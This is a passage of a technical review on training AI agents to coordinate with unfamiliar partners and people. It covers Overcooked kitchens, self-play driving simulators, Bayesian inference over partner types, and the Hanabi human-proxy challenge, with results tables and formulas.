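Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a small game. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points for standing on different green squares, which are equally far from both. One self-play run may learn "red goes up, blue goes down" and another the reverse, so a red agent from one run and a blue agent from the other go to the same square. Such a rule is little use if the squares and starting points keep changing, so the researchers trained agents on random arrangements, leaving out the original one, and then paired agents from separate runs in that original arrangement. These pairs scored 0.931, where a partner that responded perfectly would have got 0.955.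 Fictitious Co-Play did better than ordinary self-play in the arrangement it had trained on, but it failed in new ones.

It isn't obvious why this works, since two copies could still agree on a rule that covers every arrangement, such as "red takes the square further left". Perhaps it is easier to learn to watch where the other agent is heading. Agents whose networks could not remember earlier steps failed to learn the game, which supports this explanation. With two pink squares added as an alternative pair of goals, the method scored only 0.404 in the fixed arrangement, though this was still better than Fictitious Co-Play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083).

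For Overcooked, a program generated new kitchens by taking the walls of one of the five original kitchens and placing the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens that two cooks can use. Agents trained in the generated kitchens never trained in the five originals, but pairs from separate training runs scored higher there than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had. In 100 other unseen kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored nothing. All these kitchens used the same five wall plans and recipe, so the test shows that agents trained in generated kitchens can handle rearranged kitchens, but not that they can cooperate on new kinds of task.

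Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. They scored higher with the cross-environment agent than with Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001). They scored higher still with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes moves at random and the agent learns to predict its moves, but E3T had the advantage of training in the test kitchens. People still rated the cross-environment agent more highly and bumped into it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it adapted to people even when their plans were poor, which made it pleasant to work with but lowered the score.

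When the researchers varied the partners as well as the kitchens, by adding E3T's random partner moves, the score of separately trained agents paired together fell from 131 to 28 in the original five kitchens. They think the combination made learning too noisy and would need larger networks and longer training.

### A partner who avoids part of the kitchen

A designer can't always rearrange the environment. State-Blocked Coordination, which Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, introduced, leaves the kitchen alone but makes partners use it differently. A partner loses points for getting close to a chosen situation s̃:

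R̃ = R − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

Here R is the ordinary reward, s′ is the situation after the move, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, a partner that loses points on one side of a ring may learn to go around the other side. Only the partner receives information about which situation to avoid. The main agent trains equally with copies of itself and with these partners, and it always receives the ordinary reward.

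A partner that avoided essential situations, such as picking up a plate, would be useless. The program therefore chooses situations for the partner to avoid, each with a probability proportional to exp(−βΔV), where ΔV is the score that the partners lose by avoiding it. It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so it chooses almost at random at first and later tends not to choose essential situations.

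One test game requires four agents to reach four different squares. Separately trained State-Blocked agents scored 957 points together out of a possible 1,000, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play and 77 for ordinary self-play. The researchers also ran each method in the usual kitchens and paired agents from separate runs:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment cooperation | State-Blocked Coordination |
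|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

In three of these kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play did better than cross-environment cooperation, contrary to what Jha and colleagues found. But Kang and colleagues ran both methods with different settings. Their Fictitious Co-Play pool came from ten agents instead of 32 and had no untrained partners, and they list only five generated environments for cross-environment cooperation. They also tuned their own method separately for each kitchen. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether varied partners or varied kitchens work better.

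The evidence that blocking helps is stronger. Removing the blocked partners from State-Blocked Coordination lowered its score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38, so its success doesn't come only from the random moves and predictions it borrows from E3T.

Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens. They weren't told which method was which. The State-Blocked agent scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per soup and got the best ratings for coordination. The other agents were the same as in the simulations, so the doubts about their settings apply here too.

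Fictitious Co-Play, cross-environment cooperation and State-Blocked Coordination all did better with real people than ordinary self-play did. The study of Hidden-Utility Self-Play didn't include an ordinary self-play agent. Of the four human studies, only the one by Strouse and colleagues included an agent trained on human data, and that agent's model of people was poor. The studies show that simulated variety helps, but they don't show that it can replace a good model of people.

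### Self-play on the road

Driving is a mixed-motive game, since drivers have their own destinations but share an interest in not crashing. The strongest evidence for self-play without human data comes from Gigaflow, a driving system presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). One policy controls all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They behave differently from one another because the policy receives extra inputs, such as how much a collision reduces a particular driver's reward.

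*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that in a long test of this kind, Gigaflow's agents drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, defined as collisions or cars leaving the road. Gigaflow also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. In Waymax, a simulator that recreates recorded traffic scenes, it scored 99.16% on its designers' own combined measure, while the recorded human drivers scored at most 99.07%.

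No people took part in these tests. Gigaflow drove among copies of itself in the long test, among the simulator's built-in traffic in CARLA, and among cars that followed a simple rule for keeping a safe distance in Waymax. It had not trained with the CARLA or Waymax drivers, so its scores there are good evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar traffic, but people may do things that none of these programs would.

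### Where the rules of the road come from

Gigaflow used no human driving data, but its designers supplied many human conventions through the reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine separately tuned reward terms and warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

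Sisask and colleagues built a similar system for the streets of Tartu in Estonia, with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. Agents gain points for staying near the middle of a lane and facing the right way. They lose points for crossing a red light, leaving the road, colliding or accelerating too sharply. The map gives the direction of every lane, and 90% of the agents start facing that way. These agents never have to agree on which side to drive, unlike those Lerer and Peysakhovich trained.

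Drivers can settle much of the rest by watching each other. They can usually see another car coming and slow down before they know what it will do, and a crash would be bad for nearly all of them. Self-play also gives agents practice at this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which covers training from camera images, notes that agents learning together produce many dangerous encounters that hardly ever appear in human recordings.

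The agents in Tartu learned some traffic rules but not others. In 128 tests where a car had to change lanes before a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. The researchers also set up 63 junctions and roundabouts where two copies of the agent would collide unless one slowed down. A line on the side road marked where cars on that road should give way. The copies never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead. When the researchers hid the lines from the agents, the outcome changed at only one junction.

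Two copies of an agent trained by self-play can use any rule for who goes first, as long as both use the same one. A human driver on the main road expects a car on the side road to wait, so an agent on the side road that expects the driver to slow down could cause a crash. The reward did not penalise agents for crossing the lines on the road, so self-play did not favour the human rule over others.

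The agents were also unreliable around pedestrians and traffic lights. They stopped for a person waiting at a crossing in only 39% of tests. Some avoided the red-light penalty by driving in the oncoming lane, which the simulated stop line didn't cover. These agents drove far worse than Gigaflow, scoring between 17 and 30 on CARLA, and their networks were about a tenth of the size. Sisask and colleagues expect larger networks and more training to help, but also propose adding rewards or human data for rules the agents don't learn through self-play.

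Pedestrians are another problem, because a copy of a driver does not represent a pedestrian well. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same vehicle model as its cars and get their destinations in the same way.

### Half an hour of human driving

Recordings of people can supply conventions that nobody has written into the reward. In *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used a small amount of recorded driving to pull self-play towards human behaviour, according to *SPACeR* (2025). Their agents drove more like people and coordinated better with replayed human drivers, but a slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps in 200 traffic scenes.

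Cornelisse and colleagues later repeated the idea with 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The reward was simply 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. A KL penalty, similar to the one in piKL, kept the agent close to a policy cloned from human driving. They tested it in 10,000 new scenes where every other road user repeated its recorded movements:

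| Result | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Caused a collision | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Arrived with no collision and without leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |

With the human data, the agent caused two thirds fewer collisions but left the road more often, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. Its driving became more humanlike, though. Agents trained by self-play alone rushed, finishing a drive in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for agents trained with the penalty. They also crashed at higher speeds, with 23% of their collisions at more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for agents trained with the penalty.

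The comparison suggests that half an hour of recordings can partly replace Gigaflow's rewards for lane-keeping and smooth driving, since the self-play agent here had none of those rewards. It therefore doesn't show that Gigaflow itself needs human data. The replayed drivers were also imperfect stand-ins for people. They could not react, so some drove into the agent's car from behind.

### When variety is enough

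Varied training works best when people behave like something in the simulation, or when the agent can see what a person is doing and has time to respond. A slow human cook, for example, behaves much like a half-trained simulated one. An agent can also see when someone is walking anticlockwise, and can move aside if it has trained with partners who do the same.

The lever game shows what happens when the agent gets no such chance. Suppose an agent trains with partners who between them use all nine levers with a reward of 1. Even though it has met every convention, it has only a 1/9 chance of matching a new partner in the first round. If they play ten rounds and the partner never changes levers, the agent can copy the partner from the second round on and average (1/9 + 9)/10, or about 0.91, per round. Training with varied partners can teach the agent to do this, but it can't improve the agent's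 odds in the first round, and two drivers on a road may interact only once.

Secret codes are even harder. If each of Hanabi's five colour hints could mean "play" one of the five cards in a player's hand, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 possible codes. A pool of 32 partners could cover about 1% of them. Even an agent trained with all of them would still have to work out which code a new partner uses, and a wrong guess may lose the team one of its three lives. Fictitious Co-Play helped but did not solve the problem in the kitchen where Gessler and colleagues let only one cook see the recipe.

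Other-Play and off-belief learning train agents to avoid arbitrary codes, which doesn't help when people already use one. Simulation alone can't reveal which code people use, just as it can't reveal which side of the road they drive on. Gigaflow's designers specified the side through the map and the reward, while Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new driver that learned it from a few recorded actions.

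## Can an agent work out during play whom it is playing with?

An agent that has trained with many partners still has to work out which of them a new partner resembles. In the repeated lever game, it can copy the partner's last choice. In most games, though, the agent can learn a partner's habits only gradually, because several kinds of partner might take the same action. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies this problem.

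### Joining a team of strangers

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the problem as a challenge to other researchers. In one example, a cyclist falls in a park and several strangers rush to help. Someone should call an ambulance and someone else should check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and not everyone speaks the same language. Another example is pick-up soccer, in which a good player takes the centre of the field among weaker teammates and looks for a supporting role among stronger ones.

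They also proposed a way to compare two agents as teammates. The tester draws a task, then draws a team from a pool of possible teammates, accepting only a team that can score at least a set minimum on the task. The tester then removes a random member and has each of the two agents take that place in turn. After many draws, the agent with the higher total score is the better teammate for that kind of task and that pool. The result can change with the pool, so a test with one laboratory's robots is little evidence of how well an agent would work with another's.

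*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) lists the field's usual assumptions. The agent can't agree on anything with its teammates beforehand and can't change how they work. The agent and its teammates share a goal, though some may also have goals of their own. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent has the same reward.

### Candidate partners and Bayes' rule

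A common approach is to give the agent a set of candidate policies, called types, and to assume that the partner follows one of them. After each action, the agent updates the probability of every type k by Bayes' rule:

P(k | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(k) · π_k(a₁ | s₁) · … · π_k(a_t | s_t)

Here P(k) is the probability of type k before play begins, and π_k(a | s) is the probability that a partner of type k takes action a in situation s. The agent scales the results so that they add up to 1.

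Suppose type A goes left with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.2, and the agent initially thinks both types are equally likely. If the partner goes left twice, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81 for A and 0.2² = 0.04 for B, the probability that the partner is A rises to 0.81/0.85, or about 0.95. The agent then responds to the mixture of types, expecting the partner to go left again with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.87. If the players each get 8 for going the same way and 1 otherwise, going left is now worth about 7.1 to the agent, compared with 4.9 before the first move.

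In longer games, the agent can plan with a tree search that draws the partner's moves from the candidate types according to their current probabilities.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) tested this approach in a game where four predators must surround a prey that moves at random. The predators see each other but can't communicate. The researchers wrote four types of predator. The greedy type heads for the nearest free square beside the prey and mostly ignores its teammates, while the teammate-aware type makes room for them and expects them to do the same. The other two types choose their moves partly at random.

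An agent did better by planning with a correct model of its teammates than by behaving as they did. On a small board, four greedy predators caught the prey in 7.74 steps on average. Replacing one of them with an agent that knew the others were greedy and planned accordingly reduced this to 5.19. Planning with a wrong model could be worse than not planning at all. With teammate-aware partners, an agent that planned as if they were greedy took 9.92 steps, compared with 7.41 for one that copied them and 5.66 for one that planned with the right model.

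Not knowing the type in advance slowed the agent only slightly, as long as the type was one of the four. With one of the partly random types on a 20 × 20 board, the agent took 27.83 steps when it had to infer the type and 26.14 when it knew it.

### A person who fits none of the types

Bayes' rule favors the type on the agent's list that best explains the person's moves, even if every type explains them badly. Suppose a person goes left half the time, and the agent sees 10 lefts in 20 moves. Type A would produce this sequence with probability (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰ and type B with probability (0.2 × 0.8)¹⁰, which is about 315 times as large. The agent's belief in B rises above 0.99, and keeps rising with more observations like these, although B goes left only a fifth of the time.

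This confidence can lower the agent's score. Suppose the agent can also opt out of the matching game for a guaranteed 6 points. It expects about 6.6 from going right with a type B partner, so it declines the 6 and earns 4.5 on average. A simple check would have revealed the problem, since a real type B partner would go left 10 or more times in 20 only about 0.3% of the time. The update doesn't include this check because it only compares the types with each other.

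A blend of 43% A and 57% B would have predicted the person perfectly. Bayes' rule moves away from that blend because it assumes that the partner is one type throughout. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, use a gentler update, which multiplies the probability of each type by

1 − η(1 − π_k(a | s))

where η limits how much a single action can count against a type. If η is 0.5, the 20 moves in the example leave the agent's belief in B at 0.58. It then predicts a left move 49% of the time and takes the 6 points. The price is slower learning. After two lefts, the same agent would give type A a probability of only 0.71, instead of 0.95.

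An imperfect list of types can still be useful. Barrett, Stone and Kraus also tried their agent with predators that students had written for a class, using the 12 of 41 programs that could catch the prey reasonably fast. Although the agent could choose only from its own four types, its teams took an average of 26.47 steps to catch the prey on the large board, compared with 37.83 for teams made up entirely of the students' predators. When the agent kept to the behaviour of any one type, it did much worse than the students' teams.

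The agent did better still when it also learned a new type during the game. On the small board, this reduced the average from 10.26 steps to 7.98. By the end of a typical game, the agent had only about 27 observed moves from which to learn the type, and the learned type's final prediction was right just 26% of the time. Barrett and colleagues think it helped mainly by making the agent consider moves that the four known types would never make, so that the predators got stuck less often.

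Robot soccer is too complex for this kind of planning. In the version that Barrett and colleagues used, two or four attackers try to score against a defence with a goalkeeper, and the agent joins attackers from one of seven teams that other people programmed. The agent learns a separate policy for playing with each past team and uses the same gentle update to choose between the policies. This works in larger games, but each policy fits a whole team, whereas an agent with a model of each teammate can cope more easily with new combinations of players.

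### Learning the types from recorded play

Researchers had to write the early types by hand or train them one by one. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a system that finds its own types in games between simulated cooks. One network compresses 50 steps of a cook's play into eight numbers, and another uses those numbers to predict what the cook does next. The program then clusters cooks with similar numbers, and each cluster becomes a type. The second network can also play as a cook of any type, so it provides the training partners for the final agent. During this training, the agent is told its partner's type.

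During a real game, the agent has to infer the type. Every type predicts the partner's next action and loses weight if the prediction is poor. The agent then applies a rule called fixed share:

w′_k = (1 − α) w_k + α/K

Here w_k is the weight of type k after the update, K is the number of types, and α (0.4 in TALENTS) is the share of the total weight that the agent spreads evenly over all types. The agent acts on the type with the highest weight.

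The sharing helps when a partner changes strategy. Suppose a type B partner in the left–right example plays 20 typical moves and then switches to type A. An agent that uses plain Bayes' rule needs about 24 more moves before it gives A and B equal weight. With fixed share and two types, the weight of A never falls below 0.2, and a single left move puts A narrowly ahead. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without sharing failed to recognise the new partner and earned less in the second half.

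They also compared TALENTS with two other agents in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. One was trained as a single best response to the whole group of simulated cooks. The other, GAMMA, trained with cooks generated in much the same way as those for TALENTS, but without types. The scores below come from games with new simulated partners that had various preferences.

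| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS was clearly ahead in Open. It also led in Hallway, though less certainly. In Ring, its lead over the single best response was well within the margin of error. It did worse in Forced Coordination, where one cook can achieve nothing without the other. Li and colleagues suggest that TALENTS trained with too many unhelpful partners there and so had little chance to learn the task.

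In a study with 119 people, each person played one four-minute game with each agent in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either other agent (p < .05), and people rated it higher than the single best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The study did not include the agent without sharing, so it doesn't show how much of this advantage came from tracking changes during the game.

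Li and colleagues acknowledge that TALENTS can adapt only to partners who resemble its training data. Fixed share has a theoretical limit on how much worse the agent's predictions of a partner can be than those of the best sequence of types. This offers some protection when the partner is unfamiliar, but it doesn't guarantee a good score, since the response suited to the closest type may still be wrong for that person.

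### Do agents adapt if nobody tells them the type?

An agent trained with a varied group of partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play, could in principle learn to recognise them without explicit types. It could instead learn one compromise strategy that works tolerably with everyone. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that training often produces the compromise because it is easier to learn.

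A signalling game of 16 rounds shows this. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0. He then sees the true number, so he can learn Alice's code as they play. If Alice uses a different letter for each number and never changes her code, Bob would average about 12 points out of 16 by passing the first time he sees each letter and remembering what it meant.

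The researchers trained a single Bob with a pool of Alices. When the pool was small, he did about as well as their own method, which infers the partner's strategy and picks a Bob trained for it. As the pool grew, he had more trouble adapting and did worse than their method. More varied training partners can therefore make an agent worse at telling them apart, if it has to learn to do so by itself.

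In Overcooked, one method first groups the training partners by how well they work with each other's teammates, and trains a separate agent for each group. During a game, it predicts what the partner will do next, such as fetching an onion, and selects the agent for the group that best matches this prediction. It scored at least as well as a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't.

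The single agent struggled less here than in the signalling game, probably because cooks can see what their partners are doing. In Counter Circuit, it improved as its pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, though less than the new method did. All the partners in these tests were simulated.

### Keeping track of a partner out of sight

An agent can't learn about its partner from actions it doesn't see. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied a burrito kitchen in which each player sees only a window of 7 × 7 squares. Their agent, PIP, has a separate network that estimates where its partner is now, where they will be up to 20 steps later, and what they are likely to do. The simulator supplies the correct answers during training, but during play the agent has only its own view and its memory.

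In the Open kitchen, PIP scored 249 with new simulated partners, compared with 163 for GAMMA. A better way of generating training partners raised the score to 182 by itself. The predictions accounted for most of the remaining gain, and they helped most with partners who were often out of sight. But making GAMMA's own policy network predict the partner's position and actions reduced its score to 89, so the benefit depended on how the agent learned and used the predictions.

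Sixty-six people then played a two-minute game with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, a method that searches for generated partners that are difficult for its agent. Teams averaged 476 points with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and 48 people ranked PIP first. Yang and colleagues didn't include TALENTS in the comparison, although their kitchens are based on the ones TALENTS used.

### When the partner adapts too

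Copying a partner's last lever works if the partner keeps to it. If both players copy and they start with different levers, they will swap levers every round and never match. Each correctly identifies the other's last choice, but the other switches at the same time. If each instead switches with probability 1/2, then exactly one of them switches half the time, and they match after two more rounds on average.

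Most of the methods above assume partners whose policies don't change in response to the agent. The pursuit and soccer teammates reacted to the agent's position but didn't learn from its behavior. The replacement partner in the TALENTS test used a new strategy, but that strategy didn't depend on the agent's earlier actions either. Stone and colleagues noted in 2010 that even a simple repeated game can become intricate if the teammate also adapts. When the agent and its partner model each other, the agent may have to reason about what the partner thinks it will do, and so on.

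An agent can also lead a partner who adapts. In the hunting game from Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, each player earns 1 for gathering a plant, and both earn 5 if they hunt together. Suppose the partner always makes the best reply to the agent's last move. If the agent does the same and both start by gathering, they will gather forever. If the agent instead hunts alone for one turn, it gives up 1 point, and the partner joins the hunt on the next turn.

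Stone and colleagues describe a related problem in which the agent teaches. A teacher and a learner take turns pulling levers with uncertain payoffs, and share the total. The teacher knows the average payoffs, while the learner can't use the best lever and always picks whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. Suppose the best lever always pays 1, the second pays 1 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, and the third always pays 0.2. If the second lever pays nothing on the learner's first try, the learner will keep pulling the third. The teacher can then pull the second lever once, which gives up 0.2 on average but has an 80% chance of getting the learner to switch to it. Switching adds an average of 0.6 to each of the learner's later pulls. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) develops both ideas.

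In these examples, the agent leads its partner towards a better result on purpose, but it can also influence a person by accident. In Carroll and colleagues' Cramped Room, people learned to keep out of the way of a self-play agent that always took the same path. An agent that infers types could mistake such an adjustment for a preference. If it always uses the top pot, a person may use the bottom one just because it is free. The agent then infers that this person prefers the bottom pot and leaves it to them, which makes the inference look correct.

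The TALENTS and PIP studies don't show how often this happens, because people played only one short game with each agent, and the scores and ratings don't separate the agent's adjustments from the person's. A better test would change the agent's habits partway through a longer series of games. If the person went back to the top pot once it was free, that would suggest the agent had earlier learned how its own behavior affected the person, rather than what the person preferred.

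## How much do data about people help?

An agent that learns about its partner during play has to start again with each new person. Recordings of other people could give it a better starting point. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public contest in Hanabi to measure how much a small set of recordings helps an agent. Entrants may use 3,079 recorded games, and their agents then play with human proxies trained on a much larger private collection.

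### Proxies from 147,000 games

The private collection contains 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a published system that gives hints extra meanings. For example, a player may use a hint to tell their partner to play a card, or to keep one they would otherwise discard next.

The researchers built four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They began with behaviour cloning, which produced models that often followed the conventions but failed in unfamiliar situations. The two-player clones averaged about 19 points when playing with copies of themselves, but one lost all its lives, and so scored zero, in 11% of games and the other in 18%. The three-player clones did so in about 71% of games.

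The clones then improved through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from their original behaviour. This training minimises

(1 − λ) L + λ D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the one used in piKL, but with the two policies in the opposite order, so the penalty is largest when the proxy stops choosing actions that the clone often chooses. With λ at 0.2 and 0.3, the two-player proxies scored 22.97 and 22.55 with their own copies and hardly ever lost all their lives.

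A separate experiment shows why the penalty is needed. The researchers trained eight agents from the same clone, with different values of λ. The agent trained without a penalty predicted only 33% of people's moves, compared with 57% for λ = 0.08 and 67% for λ = 0.7. It played well with its own copy but badly with the clone. As in Diplomacy, self-play moved away from the human conventions it had started from.

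Dizdarević and colleagues found that the two-player proxies predicted 63% of the moves in games they were not trained on, slightly less than the clones' 67%, and cooperated well with the clones. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game that the researchers checked move by move, 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions, and most of the mistakes came from confusing one convention with another.

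These checks are good evidence that the proxies play like members of this community playing with each other. They are weaker evidence about how a person would respond to a partner with strange habits, because the recorded players all used the same system.

Entrants can't download the proxies. They register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run, with 1,000 games for each number of players. With unlimited access, an agent could train alongside the proxies and exploit their quirks, which would raise its score without making it a better partner for people. The researchers also keep most of the recordings private to encourage methods that need little human data.

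### A thousand games or none

The contest began with results for methods that the researchers ran themselves. For two players, they were:

| Method | Human games available | Average score | Median score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
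| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone, full dataset | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |
| Proxies with each other | About 100,000 | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |

The best method without human data beat every method that used the small dataset. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods can't make good use of so few games. But the games did help, since the best-response agent scored 9 points more than the plain self-play agent, which had a similar network and training. It used only 1,000 games, because the researchers kept the other 858 for choosing between training runs. With about a hundred times as many games, the same method gained only 3 more points.

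Off-belief learning had other advantages besides its way of interpreting hints. The researchers used a finished agent from the original paper, whose network remembers earlier turns, while the best-response agent's network doesn't. The table therefore doesn't separate the value of human data from the value of a better network. It also includes no method that combines off-belief learning with recordings.

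The score for plain self-play may also be lower than necessary. Forkel and colleagues found that increasing the randomness bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised self-play's two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, but they didn't test those agents with human proxies.

In Hanabi, Fictitious Co-Play trained with 144 partners, more than the 96 that had worked well in Overcooked, but still scored 7 points lower than off-belief learning. This is probably because even 144 partners cover few of the game's possible codes.

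The last column shows how well each agent's own policy predicts people's moves (lower is better). A player has 20 possible actions in two-player Hanabi, so random guessing would score about 3.0. The clone trained on the small dataset predicted people better than any other agent with the same data or less, yet it was by far the worst partner. A game lasts about 65 turns and three failed plays lose all the points, so a few mistakes can ruin a game. The clone also had few examples of recovering from a bad position, because none of the open two-player games ended with fewer than 13 points. The best-response agent had learned to respond to people rather than imitate them, and it predicted their moves much worse than random guessing.

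The ranking changes with three players. With the small dataset, penalised self-play from a clone scored 14.03, while the best response to a clone scored 11.89. The full dataset raised the best-response score to 18.80. There was no off-belief agent for three players.

### Language models at the Hanabi table

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, without training it on Hanabi. With two players it averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the H-Group conventions. Its median was zero in both cases. With three players it scored 14.38 and 14.62, slightly above every other method limited to the small dataset. However, it played only 100 games, which is too few for such a small lead to be meaningful.

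Later language models scored higher than earlier ones when playing with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points. When different models played together, their score usually fell between what the weaker and the stronger model scored with their own copies. Self-play agents' scores, by contrast, collapse in cross-play. The language models' scores aren't comparable with those in the contest, because teams kept their points after losing all their lives and no model played with the human proxies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

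### One game with a stranger

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes an agent trained on much more human data and then tested with people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the agent, piKL3, in three steps, using about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, a general board game website.

The researchers first built a model of people at different skill levels. A clone of the recorded players scored 19.72 when paired with itself. The researchers then added a piKL search, with values of λ around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and generated 250,000 new games in which the players mostly kept to human habits but chose better moves. Generating these games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. A second model learned from the games and could play at any of the four levels, with scores from 21.81 to 22.66.

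Next, the researchers trained a best response to this model, with a small penalty for moves that people rarely make. Without the penalty, an agent may learn odd moves that make the model play better but would only confuse a person. Finally, the agent searched ahead during real games to avoid serious blunders in unfamiliar situations.

In the first human experiment, 56 volunteers of varying experience each played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The partners used random names, and the programs waited before moving so they were harder to recognise.

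| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The two programs did about equally well overall. Their lead over the human experts could be due to chance, since the overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5. More strikingly, experts scored 23.14 with each other but only 9.12 with beginners, who did better with either program than with experts. Beginners make more mistakes with any partner, but experts also depend on conventions that beginners don't know. The programs had learned from a website where most players weren't experts.

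The researchers then invited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two programs, for 60 cents a point. The experts averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response (p = 0.097). They reached a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the plain best response (p = 0.058). The extra steps may help with strong players, but the evidence is weak. Neither experiment included an agent trained without human data, so we can't tell from them how much the 240,000 games helped.

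### Creating new partners from recordings

Cloning usually turns a group of people into one average player. In Overcooked, this might produce a cook who sometimes goes clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise, even though each real cook always goes the same way. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, which keeps the differences between players and uses them to create new partners.

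GAMMA uses a similar pair of networks to TALENTS, which builds on it. One turns a recorded game τ into numbers, z, that describe a player's style, and the other uses z to predict the player's next action. Together they learn to maximise

Σ log p(a_t | z, τ_<t) − β D_KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of each action a_t from the earlier part of the game, τ_<t. In the second term, q(z | τ) is the first network's probability distribution over styles for that game, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve in every dimension. This term, weighted by β, keeps q(z | τ) close to the bell curve, so that a style drawn at random from the curve is likely to give a plausible player.

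To train the final agent, the program draws a new z for each game, and the second network plays a cook with that style. The recordings can come from people, simulated cooks or both. If there are only a few human games, the program can find where their styles lie among the others and draw most partners from that region. The agent can then learn the basics of cooking from simulated play, while the human games focus its training on likely partners.

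Liang and colleagues tested agents with real players and found that GAMMA improved on earlier methods with either source of recordings. They also found that training on human data worked very well, especially in a new, more complicated kitchen. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite, but their agent trained with a single clone made from a handful of games. The disagreement suggests that human data help more when a model preserves the differences between people than when it reduces everyone to one partner.

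### Choosing the test partners

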